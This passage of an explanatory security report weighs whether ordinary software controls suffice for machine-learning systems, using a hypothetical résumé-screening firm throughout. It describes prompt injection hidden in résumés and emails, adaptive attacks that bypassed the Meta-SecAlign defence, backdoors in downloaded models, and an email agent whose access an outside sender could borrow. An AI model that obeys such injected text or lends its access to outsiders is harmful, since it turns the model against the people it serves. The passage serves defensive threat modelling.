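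*INFUSE* found a measurable improvement from a third defence, Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, but Nasr and colleagues had already bypassed it with attacks adapted to it. Meta-SecAlign may still help against applicants who copy a known trick, but the firm shouldn't rely on it to protect anything valuable.

### Validating an input that has no valid form

Input validation is a standard software security control. For example, a login page can reject any username that isn't 3 to 30 letters or digits. NIST lists input validation (SI-10) among the controls it may include in the predictive overlay. Marshall and colleagues similarly ask teams whether they have defined a "well-formed input" for their model.

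The screening firm could treat machine learning security as only an addition to software security and require each résumé to be a PDF of at most four pages with readable text. A résumé with an injected instruction can meet these requirements, and so can one from the certificate seller's applicants. The photograph of the altered stop sign is also a valid photograph.

Stricter rules would reject honest applicants, such as a candidate for a security job who describes work on prompt injection and quotes an example. The firm can't write a rule that admits every genuine résumé and excludes every harmful one, because the difference can lie in what the text means or why the applicant wrote it. An auditor might still record SI-10 as complete because the upload page checks the file type.

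The firm can define valid *outputs* more easily. Years of experience must be a number from 0 to 60, a qualification must come from a list, and an email must go to the address on the application. A program can enforce these rules even if a résumé deceives the model. The rules can't prove that an entry is true, but they prevent a résumé from adding an action or a recipient. The file check is still useful as ordinary software security, because a malicious PDF could attack the text extractor.

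Input validation works better for a factory's sensor readings. The operators know what temperatures their machines can reach, so they can reject a reading of 5,000 degrees. An intruder could still send plausible false readings, but would first have to get past the controls on the sensors and the network.

### Teams without a baseline

The premise that organisations already have the baseline is the easiest to check, and it is probably false for many machine learning teams. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* reports that practitioners leave security out of their documentation, largely because they know little about machine learning security. This evidence is indirect, since a team can have good access controls without documenting them. But without documentation, anyone who takes over the system will have trouble telling what is protected.

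A start-up with no security programme would also struggle to follow the five-nation guidance on AI agents, because it builds on an organisation's existing security. The guidance does include an appendix of cybersecurity prerequisites, according to National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026).

Commercial pressure may mean that AI companies continue to lack basic software security. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* suggests that they may repeat the software industry's habit of releasing products first and securing them later. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that the attack surface was growing faster than defenders could harden it. The participant mentioned plugins, supply chains and stolen keys, most of which are problems for ordinary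 security.

A firm that lacks basic software security controls has reason to put them in place before buying more specialised tools. Suppose a small firm has a 10% chance each year of a serious ordinary breach and an independent 2% chance of a serious attack on its model. The chance of at least one is 11.8%. A machine learning control that cuts the 2% to 0.5% would lower the total only to about 10.5%, while ordinary controls that cut the 10% to 2% would lower it to about 4%. These figures are invented, but ordinary controls would also come first for any firm whose ordinary risk is much larger than its machine learning risk and costs about as much to reduce.

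### Calls for a new foundation

Sinha and colleagues argue for combining the teams that attack ordinary software to test it with the teams that do the same for AI, but they also describe the opposing view. Its supporters think software and AI differ in kind, and want separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate rewards for finding them. They fear that treating AI as a branch of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly.

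Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether or not it goes through the model. They add that a system built from secure parts can still be insecure, and that good controls can secure a system even when its parts are insecure. An anonymous expert in the 272-person study similarly placed the vulnerability in the AI system rather than the model.

This is a good argument for having one team examine the whole system, but it doesn't show that the team's existing methods are adequate. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 69 papers on ordinary security testing and 99 on AI testing. None of the papers described an ordinary security team exploiting an AI component, and the AI teams did not report scanning for or exploiting ordinary flaws. Each group needs to learn from the other before merging them would achieve much.

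The Berryville Institute doesn't fully agree with either side. McGraw, its co-founder, has written widely on software security, and he describes the aim as "building security in" to machine learning systems. He thinks securing a system with a language model has to involve the engineering and design of that particular system. This approach keeps the methods of software security but rules out adding a few controls to a finished product. For example, adding the screening firm's form-filling design later would mean rebuilding the scorer.

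The screening firm cannot add a control for the risks inside the publisher's black box, which McGraw wants regulated, but the publisher may be able to. Whether an organisation can address a threat therefore depends partly on its role.

The most ambitious proposal is to seek mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* notes that such methods eventually proved more productive for image classifiers than defences against particular attacks, and suggests looking for something similar for language models. This would give the model's behaviour a new foundation, but the owner would still need to protect the servers, accounts and files around the model, because a guarantee about one set of weights no longer applies if an intruder replaces them.

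### Which systems additions can protect

Every system in the table below needs ordinary software security. Whether adding machine learning controls is enough depends on who can influence the model and what happens when the model is wrong.

| System | Are additions enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A factory model that recommends inspections | Usually | The owner controls the sensors, and a false alarm costs only an inspection |
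| A résumé scorer that fills in a form | Often, if the firm accepts some undeserved interviews | Each résumé affects only its own entries, and recruiters can check them |
| An assistant that offers times from one calendar | Usually | A deceived model can only offer an interview to the wrong applicant |
| An agent that reads outside email and can use every mailbox | No, with current models | Any sender may be able to borrow its access |
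| A car that recognises stop signs only by camera | No | An altered sign can cause a crash |
| A downloaded model with an undisclosed history, used for a critical decision | No, for the firm that downloads it | The firm can't examine the original data or rule out a backdoor |

The premise that each threat has a suitable control therefore holds only for some systems. The owners of those systems have often given up something, such as free-form answers, access to a mailbox or fully automatic decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with the current kind of language model, but they think application-specific agents can be made secure.

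The screening firm could move from the third row of the table to the fourth without changing its model, just by giving the assistant access to more mailboxes. It should repeat its threat modelling whenever it connects the model to a new tool or source of text.
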